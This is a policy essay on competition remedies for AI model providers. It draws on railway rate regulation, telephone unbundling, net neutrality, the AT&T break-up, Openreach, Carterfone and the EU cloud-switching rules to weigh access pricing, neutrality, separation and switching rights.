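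Congress then fixed the Act's weaknesses in stages. The Elkins Act of 1903 targeted rebates, which the commission had been unable to stop. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set maximum rates, gave its decisions the force of law and made railways keep standard accounts, according to Constitutional Law Reporter. Shippers had waited 19 years for binding rulings. In 1910, 23 years after the original Act, the Mann-Elkins Act removed the words about similar circumstances, so the clause covered towns like Troy.

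Historians and economists have found two side effects. The economist Paul MacAvoy concluded in 1965 that the railways' cartel on routes between Chicago and the East Coast was better able to maintain its rates while the commission was effective, and that rates became unstable after the courts weakened the commission. Published rates helped the railways see whether anyone was undercutting the cartel. The historian Albro Martin argued in 1971 that the commission deprived the railways of investment before the First World War by refusing to let rates keep up with costs. His argument concerns limits on the level of rates, so it has little bearing on a rule that only requires equal rates.

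### Telephone lines in America and Britain

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 tried to open local telephone service to competition, where incumbents owned the wires into people's homes. A competitor could build its own network, resell the incumbent's finished service, or rent parts of the incumbent's network, such as the line into a house or the switch that connects calls. Regulators call this last option unbundling.

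A reseller paid the retail price minus the marketing, billing and other costs that the incumbent avoided. A company that rented parts paid their forward-looking cost, which is roughly what an efficient company would spend to supply them using current technology, plus a share of common costs.

Competitors moved quickly to the second formula. *Did Mandatory Unbundling Achieve Its Purpose?* (Hausman and Sidak, 2005), a study that Vodafone commissioned, reports that resold lines fell from almost 5.4 million in 2000 to under 3.5 million by mid-2002, while rented parts rose from 1.5 million to 11.5 million. By June 2003 competitors had 14.7% of American lines.

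Hausman and Sidak argue that customers gained little, because local telephone prices rose by 2.96% a year after the Act, compared with 1.21% before it. But they also report that the average urban household rate, before taxes and fees, rose from $13.71 in 1996 to $14.55 in 2002, or about 6%. Consumer prices rose by about 15% over the same period, so the basic rate fell in real terms. Neither comparison shows what prices would have been without unbundling, particularly because state regulators also controlled them.

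The evidence on investment is just as disputed, and much of it came from companies with a stake in the outcome. Researchers working for AT&T, then the largest of the new competitors, found that a 1% cut in the rental price was associated with 2.1% to 2.9% more investment by incumbents. Researchers working for Verizon, an incumbent, found that unbundling reduced investment. Robert Crandall, an economist at Brookings, reviewed several studies and found no good evidence that rental prices had affected investment. He noticed that states where incumbents had invested most in the late 1990s had lower rental prices in 2002, and suggested that regulators might be punishing investment by cutting the price once the network existed.

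The collapse of the telecoms boom in 2000 and 2001 makes all these comparisons harder to interpret. TELUS, a Canadian telephone company, blamed the collapse, not deregulation, for the fall in investment in 2001. That explanation also weakens the claim that unbundling caused the fall.

The share of competitors' lines that used rented parts rose from 23.9% in December 1999 to 58.5% in June 2003, although supporters of unbundling had expected competitors to rent first and build later. Most of the rented lines came with the incumbent's switch, so competitors had little equipment of their own to offer a better service with. In later work, Hausman and Sidak worried that cheap rental could lead to "regulation forever".

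British competitors did start to build. *Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014) covers broadband from 2005 to 2009 at more than 5,500 of BT's local exchanges, the buildings that connect household lines to the wider network. A competitor could resell BT's connection, or it could rent only the line and install its own equipment at a cost of about £100,000 per exchange.

| Share of UK broadband subscribers | End of 2005 | End of 2009 |
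|---|---|---|
| BT's own retail service | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Resellers of BT's connection | 41.0% | 15.3% |
| Competitors with their own equipment | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| Cable | 30.8% | 22.4% |

By the end of the period, about 85% of telephone lines ran to an exchange with at least one such competitor. Their arrival increased the number of broadband subscribers only in the early years, whereas competition from cable kept increasing it. They offered faster connections than BT, averaging 3.2 megabits per second in 2009 against BT's 2.9, though cable averaged 5.4. BT's own customers did not get significantly faster service where competitors had entered. Analysys Mason's *Disentangling unbundling* points out that the fastest competitors were the last to install their equipment, which explains part of their advantage. Nardotto and colleagues had no price data, so they could not say how much users gained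 overall.

Several differences help to explain the contrast. American competitors could rent nearly the whole service at a low price, while British ones had to install equipment to take over the line. Cable supplied nearly two-thirds of American household broadband in 2003, but in Britain it reached only about half of homes and had stopped expanding. American judges cited competition from cable when they struck down part of the unbundling rules in 2002, and the federal regulator gave up most of the broadband rules in 2003. European rules were more stable, and BT put its local network into a separate division in 2005. The American studies also mostly covered telephone prices and incumbents' investment, while the British one covered broadband take-up and speed.

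The disappointing American experience with renting applies only partly to AI, because telephone regulators hoped that competitors would eventually build their own networks. A rule on model access is meant to keep the application market competitive, which it can do even if developers never train a model. But the British result suggests that developers need enough control over the product to make something better than the provider's own application. Equal access to a chatbot with fixed instructions would be worth much less to them than equal access to the model.

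### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules require internet providers to carry lawful traffic without blocking it, slowing it down or selling faster delivery. Law professor Tim Wu proposed them in 2003, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted, repealed and readopted them over the next two decades.

- The FCC adopted rules in 2010, and the D.C. Circuit struck down most of them in 2014.
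- It adopted stronger rules in 2015, which the same court upheld in 2016.
- It repealed those rules in 2017, after a change of president.
- It restored them in April 2024, after another change, and the Sixth Circuit struck them down in January 2025.

The main legal dispute over net neutrality was whether Congress had given the FCC the power to impose it on broadband providers. An FTC rule for AI models would raise the same question about the FTC's authority unless Congress passed new legislation. Ramzanali and Rajan expect a lawsuit if the FTC tries, and would prefer Congress to pass a statute. States could also act, as California did with its 2018 net neutrality law, which survived a Ninth Circuit challenge in 2022. The federal net neutrality rules are poor evidence of how such regulation affects investment, because internet providers could expect each set of rules to last only a few years.

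Net neutrality required equal treatment without setting prices. This worked because internet providers mostly charged households, while the websites that needed protection paid them nothing. Application developers do pay model providers, so a rule for AI has to address the price.

### Two ways to set an access price

Suppose a provider sells its own application for 60 a month. Serving the model costs it 10 per user and everything else costs it 25, so it earns 25. One way to decide what a rival application should pay for the model is the efficient component pricing rule:

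access price = owner's retail price − owner's own downstream cost.

In this example, the access price is 60 − 25 = 35. A rival that spends 20 on everything else has a total cost of 55 and can undercut the provider, while one that spends 30 has a total cost of 65 and cannot. The rule therefore keeps out rivals that are less efficient than the provider, unless users prefer their product.

The rule also removes the provider's motive to exclude rivals, because the provider earns 25 from each user whether it sells the application or only the model. The earlier formula for a refusal divides the profit on model sales by the profit on the provider's own application. Under this rule that ratio is 1, so refusing would be profitable only if more than all of the rival's customers moved to the provider, which is impossible.

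The rule's weakness is that it takes the retail price of 60 as given. If competition would have brought that price down to 35, the provider is earning a monopoly profit of 25 per user, and the rule guarantees that profit. Users save at most 5, which is the rival's cost advantage, and they save that much only if several such rivals compete.

A cost-based rule sets the access price according to what the model costs to supply. Serving each user costs 10 a month. If training costs 900 a month and the model has 100 users, each user's fair share of training is 9, which gives an access price of 19.

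| Access price | Provider's profit on a rival's user | Lowest price from a rival with other costs of 20 | Lowest price from a rival with other costs of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (retail price minus downstream cost) | 25 | 55 | 65 |
| 19 (cost plus a share of training) | 9 | 39 | 49 |
| 10 (cost of serving only) | 0 | 30 | 40 |

Users can pay far less under a cost-based rule, but the rule makes the provider prefer its own customers to the rival's. With an access price of 19 and its own application still priced at 60, the provider would gain from cutting off the rival if more than 36% of the rival's customers moved to it. At an access price of 10, it would gain if any of them moved. The law would forbid the provider from openly refusing to supply the rival, so it would be tempted to give the rival poor service instead. The quality of the rival's service therefore needs closer checking when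 the regulated price is lower.

A less efficient rival can also enter under the cost-based rule, as long as the provider keeps its retail price high. Such entry wastes some resources, but it may be worth accepting for a while if it forces the provider to cut its price.

#### Applying the formulas to tokens

Both formulas need figures that are hard to determine for AI. The retail-minus rule depends on how many tokens subscribers use. In the earlier example of 100 subscribers on a $20 plan, the plans bring in $1,900 after hosting costs, and the tokens would cost $997 at API prices, so the formula would let the provider charge nearly double its list price. Applied to the 20 heavy users alone, it would allow only about half the list price. The provider would argue for counting all subscribers, and the makers of independent coding tools for counting only the heavy users.

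The cost-based rule depends on a forecast of use, because a training cost of 900 adds 9 per user if there are 100 users and 18 if there are 50. It also depends on which technology the regulator uses to calculate cost. A telephone line lasts for decades, so its cost with current technology is a reasonable guide to what the owner has to recover. If the price of model access followed the 13-fold yearly fall in cost that Epoch AI estimated, it would drop from 10 to below 1 within a year, and a provider that trained its model a year earlier might never recover its spending.

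The investment objection is strongest here. A telephone company that loses money on regulated lines still has the lines, but an AI provider decides every few months whether to pay for another model, so it can quickly cut investment if the regulated price is low. Besanson advises against cost-based pricing because it would reduce innovation, although his model does not estimate by how much.

Price regulation also has no effect when substitutes already keep the price below the ceiling. In the earlier example of an improved rival model, the leader could charge no more than 17, so a ceiling of 19 or 35 would change nothing. With the substitutes available in December 2026, a regulator would have to do all the difficult work of setting a price and would rarely lower one. A pricing formula would be worth the trouble if one provider kept a clear lead for years and charged well above cost.

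### What the AI proposals specify

The two most detailed proposals for AI models avoid price formulas. Both let the provider choose its price and forbid it to discriminate.

The first is the neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan published with a draft statute in January 2026. Using language from the Communications Act of 1934, it forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers. Ramzanali repeated the proposal in May with Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it adopted the 2015 net neutrality rules. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) accept that providers may build applications, and object only when providers use their control of the model to hold back competitors.

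The second is "neutral inference", proposed by Besanson and Celani. Inference is the running of a trained model, which is what developers buy through an API. Providers would have to give rivals the same quality of service as their own applications, offer them fair and non-discriminatory terms, and keep records of how their AI systems choose between outside tools. If a user asked an assistant to book a flight, for example, the provider would record which booking services the assistant could have used, which it chose, and whether a commercial deal had influenced the choice.

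| Question | Vanderbilt draft statute | Neutral inference |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Anyone who offers a foundation model | Providers that pass tests of dependence, integration and conduct |
| Who must get equal terms? | "Similarly situated" customers, undefined | The same, after allowing for cost and risk |
| What price? | Any published price that does not discriminate unreasonably | Fair terms, equal for rivals and non-rivals |
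| Which quality measures? | Speed, usage limits, uptime and model versions, with no thresholds | Delay, errors and limits, with a tolerance |
| Who checks? | Undecided | Periodic audits |
| How soon do disputes end? | No deadline | "Fast", with no number |

#### Coverage

The draft statute has no size threshold, and its definition of a foundation model covers almost any machine-learning component that turns inputs into outputs. Even a ten-person company selling access to a model that recognises plant diseases would have to publish all its prices and discounts. The rule does not need to cover such companies, because a small seller with many competitors has no power to exclude anyone.

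Besanson and Celani would cover a provider only if there is evidence that it acts as a gatekeeper. In a later paper, Besanson turns this into four conditions. Three are scores that must exceed 0.5 on scales he does not fully define, and the fourth is a measured gap in quality or in access to models. He listed Google and OpenAI as meeting all four in April 2026, but the gaps he used came from his model and were not measured. Waiting for proof of discrimination also leaves the first victims without protection. A simpler test would cover providers that earn more than a fixed amount of API revenue and sell applications that compete with their customers. Regulators could check both conditions using company accounts and product lists.

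#### Similarly situated customers

The ruling on Troy shows why this definition matters. If a provider can count competition for a customer's business as a difference between customers, it can give good terms to a developer with several models to choose from and bad terms to one with no alternative. The rule should therefore list the differences that justify different terms, such as volume, contract length, region and security checks, and explicitly exclude a customer's alternatives.

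An equal treatment rule also has to specify whether the customer's owner matters. Ramzanali and Rajan write that their rule would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. But Anthropic could have answered that a company about to join OpenAI was not in the same position as its other customers, and the draft does not settle whether that difference counts. If the new owner trains its own models, the rule could let the provider audit the customer or forbid it to store outputs, and allow the provider to refuse service only after trying those measures.

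The draft covers customers that the provider owns or operates, but an application built inside the company, such as a coding tool, does not pay for tokens, so it has no invoice to compare with a rival's. The imputation test fills that gap by treating the application as if it paid the API price. The draft's ban on bundling model access with a product "not required" to provide it might go much further, because read literally it could outlaw a flat subscription that includes both a chatbot and a coding tool.

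#### Published prices

The draft would make providers publish every price and discount. Developers could then see whether a rival was paying less, but providers could also see each other's prices. With three large sellers, each would learn within days, as railways did under the 1887 Act, if another had cut its price for a big customer. Each would therefore have less to gain from such a cut.

Public, equal terms would also let a sole supplier raise the price to users again if, as in Hart and Tirole's example, only secret discounts had kept it down. Competition from other models would prevent much of this today, but a neutrality rule is meant to be most useful when that competition is weak. Providers could instead report discounts to the regulator in confidence, which would reveal discrimination without showing competitors the terms.

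Strictly equal prices can also leave some developers without access. In the earlier example, the translation tool lost its access when the provider charged everyone 35. The draft avoids this by allowing different tiers of service at different prices, as long as every similar customer can buy them. The provider could exploit this rule by designing a tier that only its own application could use.

#### Investment and tolerance

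Equal treatment threatens investment less than a regulated price does, because the provider still chooses what to charge. The provider loses only the extra profit it would have earned by favouring its own application. In Besanson's analysis, some of that profit helps to pay for better infrastructure, so he would allow small differences in quality. He suggests allowing 10% to 15%, a judgement that he says does not come from his model. The stronger reason to allow small differences is that two measurements of the same service never match exactly.

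#### Short capacity

The draft forbids a provider from favouring its affiliates when computing power is scarce, but it does not specify how to divide the remaining capacity. Suppose a provider's own application uses 60 units of capacity and independent developers use 40, and an outage reduces the total to 80. If the provider keeps its 60, the developers lose half of theirs. If everyone is cut by a fifth, the provider's application gets 48 and the developers get 32.

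Equal percentage cuts are easy to check, but they favour established customers, because a startup whose use had doubled in a month would get a share based on its old size. Equal cuts also remove the reason to reserve capacity in advance. A provider could instead sell reserved capacity at a published price and require its own application to buy on the same terms. The draft's clause on affiliates would not have settled the Windsurf case, because Anthropic said it was keeping capacity for long-term customers. Under a reservation system, the dispute would have been over whether Anthropic had offered Windsurf the same contract as other customers.

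#### Frequent new models

A telephone regulator could spend a year on one decision because the lines did not change, but a rule that named a specific AI model would soon be useless. The draft deals with this by listing "version availability" among the things a provider may not use to discriminate. A regulator could check compliance with that part without a formula, by comparing the date a model reached the provider's own application with the date developers could buy it. This would address the delays that hurt developers whose customers always want the newest model.

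#### Safety and misuse

An equal-treatment rule has to let providers refuse criminals and hold back dangerous models. The draft does not require providers to supply companies that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on government security lists. Its clause on fraud and misuse, however, says that the law does not *require* a provider to protect against malicious activity, when it plainly means that the law does not *prevent* the provider from doing so. A court would probably recognize the intended meaning, but the exception is important enough that the wording should be corrected.

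A broad safety exception would let a provider justify any refusal as a precaution. Besanson's more careful version would require a provider that gives its best model only to selected customers to publish its reason, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and say what conditions would end the restriction. He judges that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview met these requirements in April 2026, but he would check again at each release. A neutrality rule might not have covered the hidden June 2026 limits on building language models, because they applied to all Fable customers alike.

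#### Checking and deadlines

Narechania and Sitaraman warn that equal-treatment rules are harder to police than a ban on owning both businesses, partly because companies may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore probably miss most cases. Regular audits from ordinary accounts, which developers can also run themselves, do not require any customer to come forward. The draft statute does not specify which agency would do this or whether developers could sue.

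The 1887 Act also shows that a right to equal terms does little good unless it can be enforced quickly. If a decision takes a year, the developer will usually have switched models or closed by then. Neither AI proposal sets a deadline, but Besanson and Celani would allow interim measures while a case is pending.

The simplest interim measure is to continue the existing supply at the usual price until the regulator decides, much as the court in the St. Louis railway case could admit a railway during a dispute. The provider would collect its normal revenue, so a mistaken order would cost it little unless its capacity was full. In response to a serious safety threat, the provider could suspend the developer immediately and justify the suspension to the regulator within a few days.

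## Choosing a remedy: separation, interoperability and easier switching

Under an equal-treatment rule, a provider with its own application still gains when a rival application does badly, so a regulator has to keep monitoring the provider. Separation removes some or all of that gain, either by barring the provider from selling applications or by making it run them as an independent business. Interoperability and switching rules make it easier for developers to change providers but don't change the provider's incentive to disadvantage rivals.

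### Railways that owned coal mines

In 1905 a group of railways carried about four-fifths of the 61 million tons of anthracite, a hard coal, mined in Pennsylvania. They or their subsidiaries had mined 70% to 75% of what they carried. The remaining mines depended on these competitors to reach their customers.

Congress tried to end this with the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act of 1906. From May 1908, a railway could not carry goods across state lines if it had produced them or had "any interest, direct or indirect" in them. Congress exempted timber and anything the railway needed for its own operations.

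In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the clause but interpreted it narrowly. A railway could still carry coal from its own mines if it sold the coal in good faith before loading it, and it could carry coal for a company in which it owned shares. *Railroads Cannot Haul Coal to Market from Their Own Coal Mines*, a newspaper article from that May, said in its headline that the Court had opened "a Big Hole in the Law".

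The Court narrowed the loophole two years later, and officials predicted that the railways would have to leave the coal business, according to *Out of Coal Trade*, another newspaper report. By then, one railway had set up a coal company and offered the shares to its shareholders, with a dividend large enough to pay for them. The coal company agreed to buy only from the railway. In 1915 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against that contract but let the same people keep owning both companies. In 1936 it allowed a railway wholly owned by US Steel to carry US Steel's goods.

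The railways and mines lost little coordination because they were barely separated. Full separation could have caused a real loss, since Pennsylvania had encouraged railways to finance mines for half a century and output had grown enormously. A similar rule for AI would have to cover common ownership from the start. If it barred only the company that runs the model from selling applications, SpaceX could comply by keeping Grok and Cursor in separate subsidiaries.

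### The break-up of AT&T

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum* summarises its theory as being that no long-distance company could feasibly duplicate the local telephone networks, which AT&T also owned. AT&T settled in 1982 and gave up its local companies on January 1, 1984. Seven regional companies took them over. The settlement barred the regional companies from selling long-distance service and required them to give every long-distance carrier connections as good as AT&T's. Customers could then choose a carrier once, and all their ordinary long-distance calls went to it.

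Zolnierek, Rangos and Eisner (1998), in *Long Distance Market Shares*, tracked AT&T's share of interstate calling minutes for the FCC.

| Period | AT&T's share of interstate minutes |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 1984 | 84.2% |
| 1987 | 72.0% |
| 1990 | 62.6% |
| 1993 | 60.2% |
| 1997 | 51.4% |

AT&T's traffic doubled over the period, while its rivals' grew more than tenfold. By the end of 1996, more than 600 companies had long-distance customers. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from 90% in 1984 to just under half in 1997, according to the FCC (1999).

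The break-up was only part of the reason AT&T lost market share. Shepherd and Graniere (1990) argued that regulation had sped up the decline by stopping AT&T from matching or undercutting its rivals' prices. Shepherd expected AT&T's share to stabilise or recover as those limits disappeared. Its share kept falling, but more slowly, by about 1.6 percentage points a year after 1990 compared with about 3.5 before.

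A few years after the break-up, interstate call charges had fallen by 15% to 30%, but local charges had risen by 40% and the average household phone bill by 20%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rivals Wince in Pain as FCC Squeezes AT&T*. The FCC had moved part of the cost of local lines from long-distance charges to a monthly fee on every line, which made long-distance calls cheaper and local service more expensive. A consultant quoted in the article credited regulation for the cheaper long-distance calls, which seems at least partly right for those first years.

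Customers lost the convenience of having one company responsible for the whole call. They also lost seven strong potential competitors in long distance, because the regional companies had to stay out of that market until a 1996 act of Congress gave them a way in. The separation worked because the local network stayed a monopoly for many years and the order also required equal connections. AT&T's rivals needed more than a decade to win half the market, while a model provider's lead has lasted months.

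### Drawing a line through a changing product

The FCC also tried a milder form of separation in its Computer Inquiries. From 1971, large telephone companies could sell data processing only through separate subsidiaries. In 1980 the FCC divided services into "basic" ones, which carried information unchanged, and "enhanced" ones, which processed it. AT&T could sell enhanced services only through a subsidiary with its own staff and accounts, which had to buy lines on the same terms as everyone else. Thousands of small internet providers later built their businesses on those ordinary lines.

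The boundary caused trouble for voice mail, which counted as an enhanced service because it stores messages, although the cheapest place to put it was inside the telephone exchange. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated in 1997 that regulation had delayed voice mail by years, costing American consumers more than $1 billion a year. Hausman had worked for telephone companies, but the FCC itself came to think that separate subsidiaries were too costly, and in 1986 it began replacing them with rules on equal connections.

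The boundary between a model and an application moves even faster. Developers first built web search, code execution and memory of earlier conversations around models, and providers now sell these features through the API. If a regulator had fixed the boundary in 2023, providers might have needed permission to add them, and small developers would have had to build them themselves.

### Openreach

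In 2005 the British regulator Ofcom was ready to refer BT for an investigation that could have ended in a break-up. BT offered to put its local network into a new division, Openreach, which opened in January 2006. BT still owned the network, but Openreach had to sell the same products to BT's retail business and its rivals, at the same prices and through the same ordering systems.

BT's rivals had unbundled about 200,000 lines at the end of 2005 and more than six million four years later. Ofcom had also pushed down the rent for a line shortly before, so the separation was only one cause. The separation probably mattered because rivals were deciding whether to install their own equipment in each exchange, and would hesitate if BT could connect its own customers first.

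BT set aside £70 million for the change in its first year, and more later. Fixing a fault now often involved two companies, the retailer that took the complaint and Openreach, which sent the engineer. In 2017 Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had cut the compensation it owed rivals for installing business lines late. Ofcom had also concluded that BT still had too much influence over Openreach's investment, and BT agreed that year to make it a legally separate company with its own board. It had been easier to secure equal terms for the existing product than equal influence over the next one, and developers who want new models on time would face the same difficulty.

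### What European railways reveal about cost

European countries have organised their railways differently since the 1990s, so researchers can compare costs. Sweden and Britain separated the tracks from the trains, while Germany kept both in one group.

Growitsch and Wetzel (2009) compared 54 railway companies in 27 countries and found that integration saved money for most of them. Mizutani and Uranishi studied 30 railways in Europe and East Asia from 1994 to 2007 and found that separation lowered costs on lightly used networks and raised them on busy ones. A 2012 study for a railway trade association used similar methods and estimated that full separation across Europe would add about €5.8 billion a year to costs. Some of the association's largest members were integrated railways, but the study's findings are consistent with the independent work.

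Contracts and lawyers were only a small part of the extra cost of separating track from trains. More of it came from decisions that suited one company and hurt the other, such as the track owner saving money on repairs that the trains needed. After a broken rail killed four people at Hatfield in 2000, the company that owned Britain's tracks knew so little about their condition that it imposed speed limits across the country, and trains ran late for months.

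### Separating models from applications

Separating an AI product from its model provider would cost more when the model and software change together, much as separating track from trains costs more on a busy railway line. Coding agents are the clearest case, because providers train new models on the kinds of work the agents do. Separation would cost translation tools less, because they mostly need a stable model and a published interface, but providers also have less reason to exclude them.

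A full separation would stop a provider from gaining customers by cutting off a rival. In the subscription example, the provider earned $7 a month from selling tokens to the rival or $12 from a subscriber of its own. Without the $12, cutting off the rival would only lose it the $7. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman favour adding such tools to antitrust law because they work before anyone has to prove harm in court.

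Separation has three weaknesses as a remedy for AI.

- It would not lower the price of the model.
- Where a developer has market power of its own, two companies would each add a markup. In the earlier example this raised the price to users from 70 to 100.
- It would not have prevented most of the known refusals, because providers mostly aimed them at rivals in *models*.

Separation would take away application revenue that helps pay for training. That cost would be hard to justify while several providers have similar models.

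An arrangement like Openreach would cost less. The provider could keep its application, but the application team would have to buy through the public API, at the public price, and get new models on the same day as other developers. This would make a margin squeeze visible in the provider's accounts. Engineers would lose early access to unfinished models, which may provide much of the benefit of integration, so a sensible rule might allow joint testing and forbid only selling products built on a new model before other developers can use it. Openreach worked because Ofcom could threaten a harsher remedy and because a telephone line was easy to define. An AI regulator would have to create both conditions.

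### The right to connect

AT&T used to forbid customers to attach anything to its network that it had not supplied. Thomas Carter sold a device that linked a telephone to a two-way radio so that people on remote ranches and oil fields could take calls. In 1968 the FCC ruled in his favour, allowing customers to connect any device that did not harm the network.

AT&T then demanded that customers rent a protective box from AT&T to sit between its lines and other companies' equipment. The FCC ended this requirement in the late 1970s with published technical standards, a standard plug and a registration scheme. Any manufacturer whose device met the standards could sell it. By 1983 "a veritable flood of suppliers" competed with AT&T in this equipment, according to *Regulation, deregulation, and antitrust in the telecommunications industry* (1983). The change caused few coordination problems, because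 the plug set a clear boundary between the network and customers' equipment and the predicted harm to the network did not appear.

*Carterfone* worked because AT&T did not control the safety test. Independent certification could similarly help developers when a provider cites misuse as a reason to refuse access. An outside body could certify that an application stores no outputs for training and screens its users, and the provider would then need a specific reason to refuse it. The provider would bear some risk that the certifier missed something, and small developers would have to pay for the audit.

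Requiring common API formats would be a weaker remedy, because developers mostly have them already. Many companies copy the request format that OpenAI introduced, and Anthropic's protocol for connecting models to outside tools has spread to its competitors. The developer in the earlier example paid $100,000 a month and would have spent $60,000 on switching. If a compulsory format cut the switching cost by $10,000, the price rise the developer would tolerate for a year would fall only from 5% to 4.2%. A fixed format could also delay new features, as the FCC's definitions delayed voice mail.

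### Taking the number along

The biggest obstacle to switching telephone companies was often losing a number that other people knew. From November 2003, American mobile companies had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched. Minjung Park (2011) found that, within seven months, prices had fallen by about 1% for the smallest plans, 5% for medium ones and 7% for the largest. The largest plans served the heaviest users, who had the most to lose from a new number.

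Sean Lyons (2006) compared many countries and found that mobile number portability lowered prices and increased switching where a transfer took five days or less, but found no such effect where it took longer. Portability can also favour large companies. In Hong Kong, customers moved to the bigger networks, which offered cheap calls between their own subscribers, and the market became more concentrated.

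Phone number portability took some coordination, because networks had to build and share a database of which company served each number, but nobody had to rebuild the phone service itself.

For an application developer, the equivalent of the number is everything it has learned about making a model do its task: instructions, test questions, corrected answers and the examples used for further training. If the developer could reuse most of this and switch for $20,000, it would tolerate a price rise of only about 1.7% before switching. A provider could export the examples and usage records cheaply. Exporting the adapted model would not be useful, because it contains the provider's own weights and would not work with another company's model.

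The main obstacle is contractual. A developer that trained an open-weight replacement on two years of its own product's answers might violate OpenAI's ban on using outputs to develop competing models. A portability right would need an exception to such bans that lets developers adapt a replacement for their own applications. This would make distillation easier, which providers have good reason to fear. Limiting the exception to records from the developer's existing customers, and forbidding the developer to sell the adapted model, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

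### Leaving a cloud

The newest switching rules cover cloud computing, where customers have stored data and built software that depends on one company's tools. The EU's Data Act has applied to cloud contracts since September 2025. A customer need give no more than two months' notice, and the provider then has 30 days to help it move. If the provider shows that 30 days is not technically feasible, it can take up to seven months, according to the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026).

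Until January 12, 2027, a cloud company may charge what a switch actually costs it. After that it may charge nothing for the switch, including the transfer of data out. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, lists what customers will still pay:

- penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early,
- transfer costs when they use two clouds side by side,
- both providers' bills during the move, and
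- engineers to test the applications and rebuild features that the new cloud lacks.

Companies that rent out computing power must help customers who switch clouds get equivalent functions on the new one. Companies that sell finished software only have to offer open interfaces and export data in a usable format. No seller has to rebuild the service elsewhere.

It is too early to measure the effect on prices. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, reported patchy awareness among customers and no immediate sign that national regulators were preparing to enforce the rules. Lawmakers were also discussing exemptions, and a Council draft of April 2026 would have exempted some adapted services under older contracts from most of the duties (Götz, 2026). Software startups have objected too. France Digitale's *Data Act What impact on European SaaS startups and scaleups* (2025) asks the EU to preserve fixed-term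 contracts. Making it easier to leave has a real drawback, because a small company may need a two-year commitment to plan its spending.

The British inquiry ended in July 2025, when the CMA's panel found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. It blamed transfer fees, technical differences and Microsoft's software licences, which made Microsoft's products more expensive to run on rival clouds. The panel ordered no changes, but recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies strategic market status, starting early in 2026. The Data Act protects only customers in the EU, so British customers still rely on the CMA and on voluntary offers. In September 2025, for example, Google stopped charging transfer fees to customers in the EU and UK who run work on its cloud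 and another in parallel.

#### The Commission's cloud decisions

The Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under the Digital Markets Act on December 8, 2026, after investigations that took about a year. It did so although both fell short of the usual thresholds, partly because a cloud's users are hard to count when most of the business comes through company contracts. Its reasons included nearly two decades of leadership, customers' dependence, and proprietary features that made leaving hard, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). The Commission also said that heavy investment in AI services was strengthening that dependence.

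The two companies have six months to comply. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, identifies two duties that suit cloud services: gatekeepers may not restrict customers from switching between the software services they reach through the platform, and they must provide continuous data portability. The Commission could apply the first duty to a cloud provider that made it hard for customers to move from its own AI model to another company's. Few of the other duties suit cloud services. A third investigation, into whether the rules are adequate, is still open.

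### Does the Data Act cover model APIs?

Whether the Data Act's switching rules cover a model API depends on whether the API is a "data processing service", which the Act defines as on-demand access to shared, adjustable computing resources. Gauci's *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* argues that an API sold to businesses by the token almost certainly qualifies, because the customer is in substance buying computing. Models sold through Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's cloud qualify even more clearly. A consumer chatbot probably does not, because its user is buying answers, much as a streaming subscriber is buying music.

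I find Gauci's reading persuasive, but no court has ruled on it, and the Commission's guidance is not binding. Even if Gauci is right, developers would gain less than cloud customers. A billion tokens of text take up about four gigabytes, so at a typical cloud rate of 9 cents a gigabyte, the transfer fee would be about 36 cents. Gauci also notes that the law gives no right to a model's weights. The most useful right would be to leave a long contract on two months' notice. The EU could later require a common interface by listing a standard in its official register, but providers would have at least twelve months to adopt it, and several generations of models could be released in that time.

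The largest gap, which Constantin points out, is that the rules protect customers who leave a provider but not customers whom a provider refuses to serve. Cursor could have used the rules to leave OpenAI, but not to make OpenAI keep serving it.

### Exit fees and notice

For model access, the main exit fee is the minimum spending in a long contract. Suppose a developer commits to paying $100,000 a month for two years, after a 10% discount, and wants to leave after six months. If it owes the remaining commitment, leaving costs $1.8 million. If it only has to repay the discount it has received, leaving costs about $67,000. Limiting the exit fee to that repayment would still allow discounts and make a better rival worth considering. Providers would give smaller discounts, because they use these commitments to plan their own purchases of computing.

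A minimum notice period is the least burdensome remedy for a sudden refusal to supply. Windsurf had less than five days' notice and Cursor about two and a half months. A 90-day rule would have covered the six weeks of adaptation in the earlier example and left time to warn customers. Hospitals and law firms might need longer. The EU set a precedent in 2019, when it required online marketplaces to give sellers 30 days' notice and reasons before closing their accounts. Because a provider would have to keep serving a customer it distrusts, the rule would need an exception for serious misuse. A provider already at full capacity might also lose other sales. The developer should get access to models released during the notice period too, or the provider could comply while the developer's product fell behind.

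Notice helps only a developer that can switch to another provider. The customers who gained from number portability could already choose among several networks when the rule took effect.

### Supporting open-weight models

Open-weight models provide an alternative to frontier providers for the many tasks that do not need the newest model. A partial precedent is the 1956 settlement that required AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents free of charge and barred it from industries outside telecommunications. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) cites research that found a 15% rise in follow-on innovation in other fields, much of it from small and medium-sized companies. The research found no such increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T still controlled the main customer. The free patents helped companies that could reach buyers without AT&T's cooperation.

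An order to publish model weights would be much harsher than an order to license old patents. It would reduce the provider's incentive to train the next model, and nobody could withdraw the weights if they proved dangerous. Publishing two-year-old models would be safer but nearly useless, because open models already catch up so quickly.

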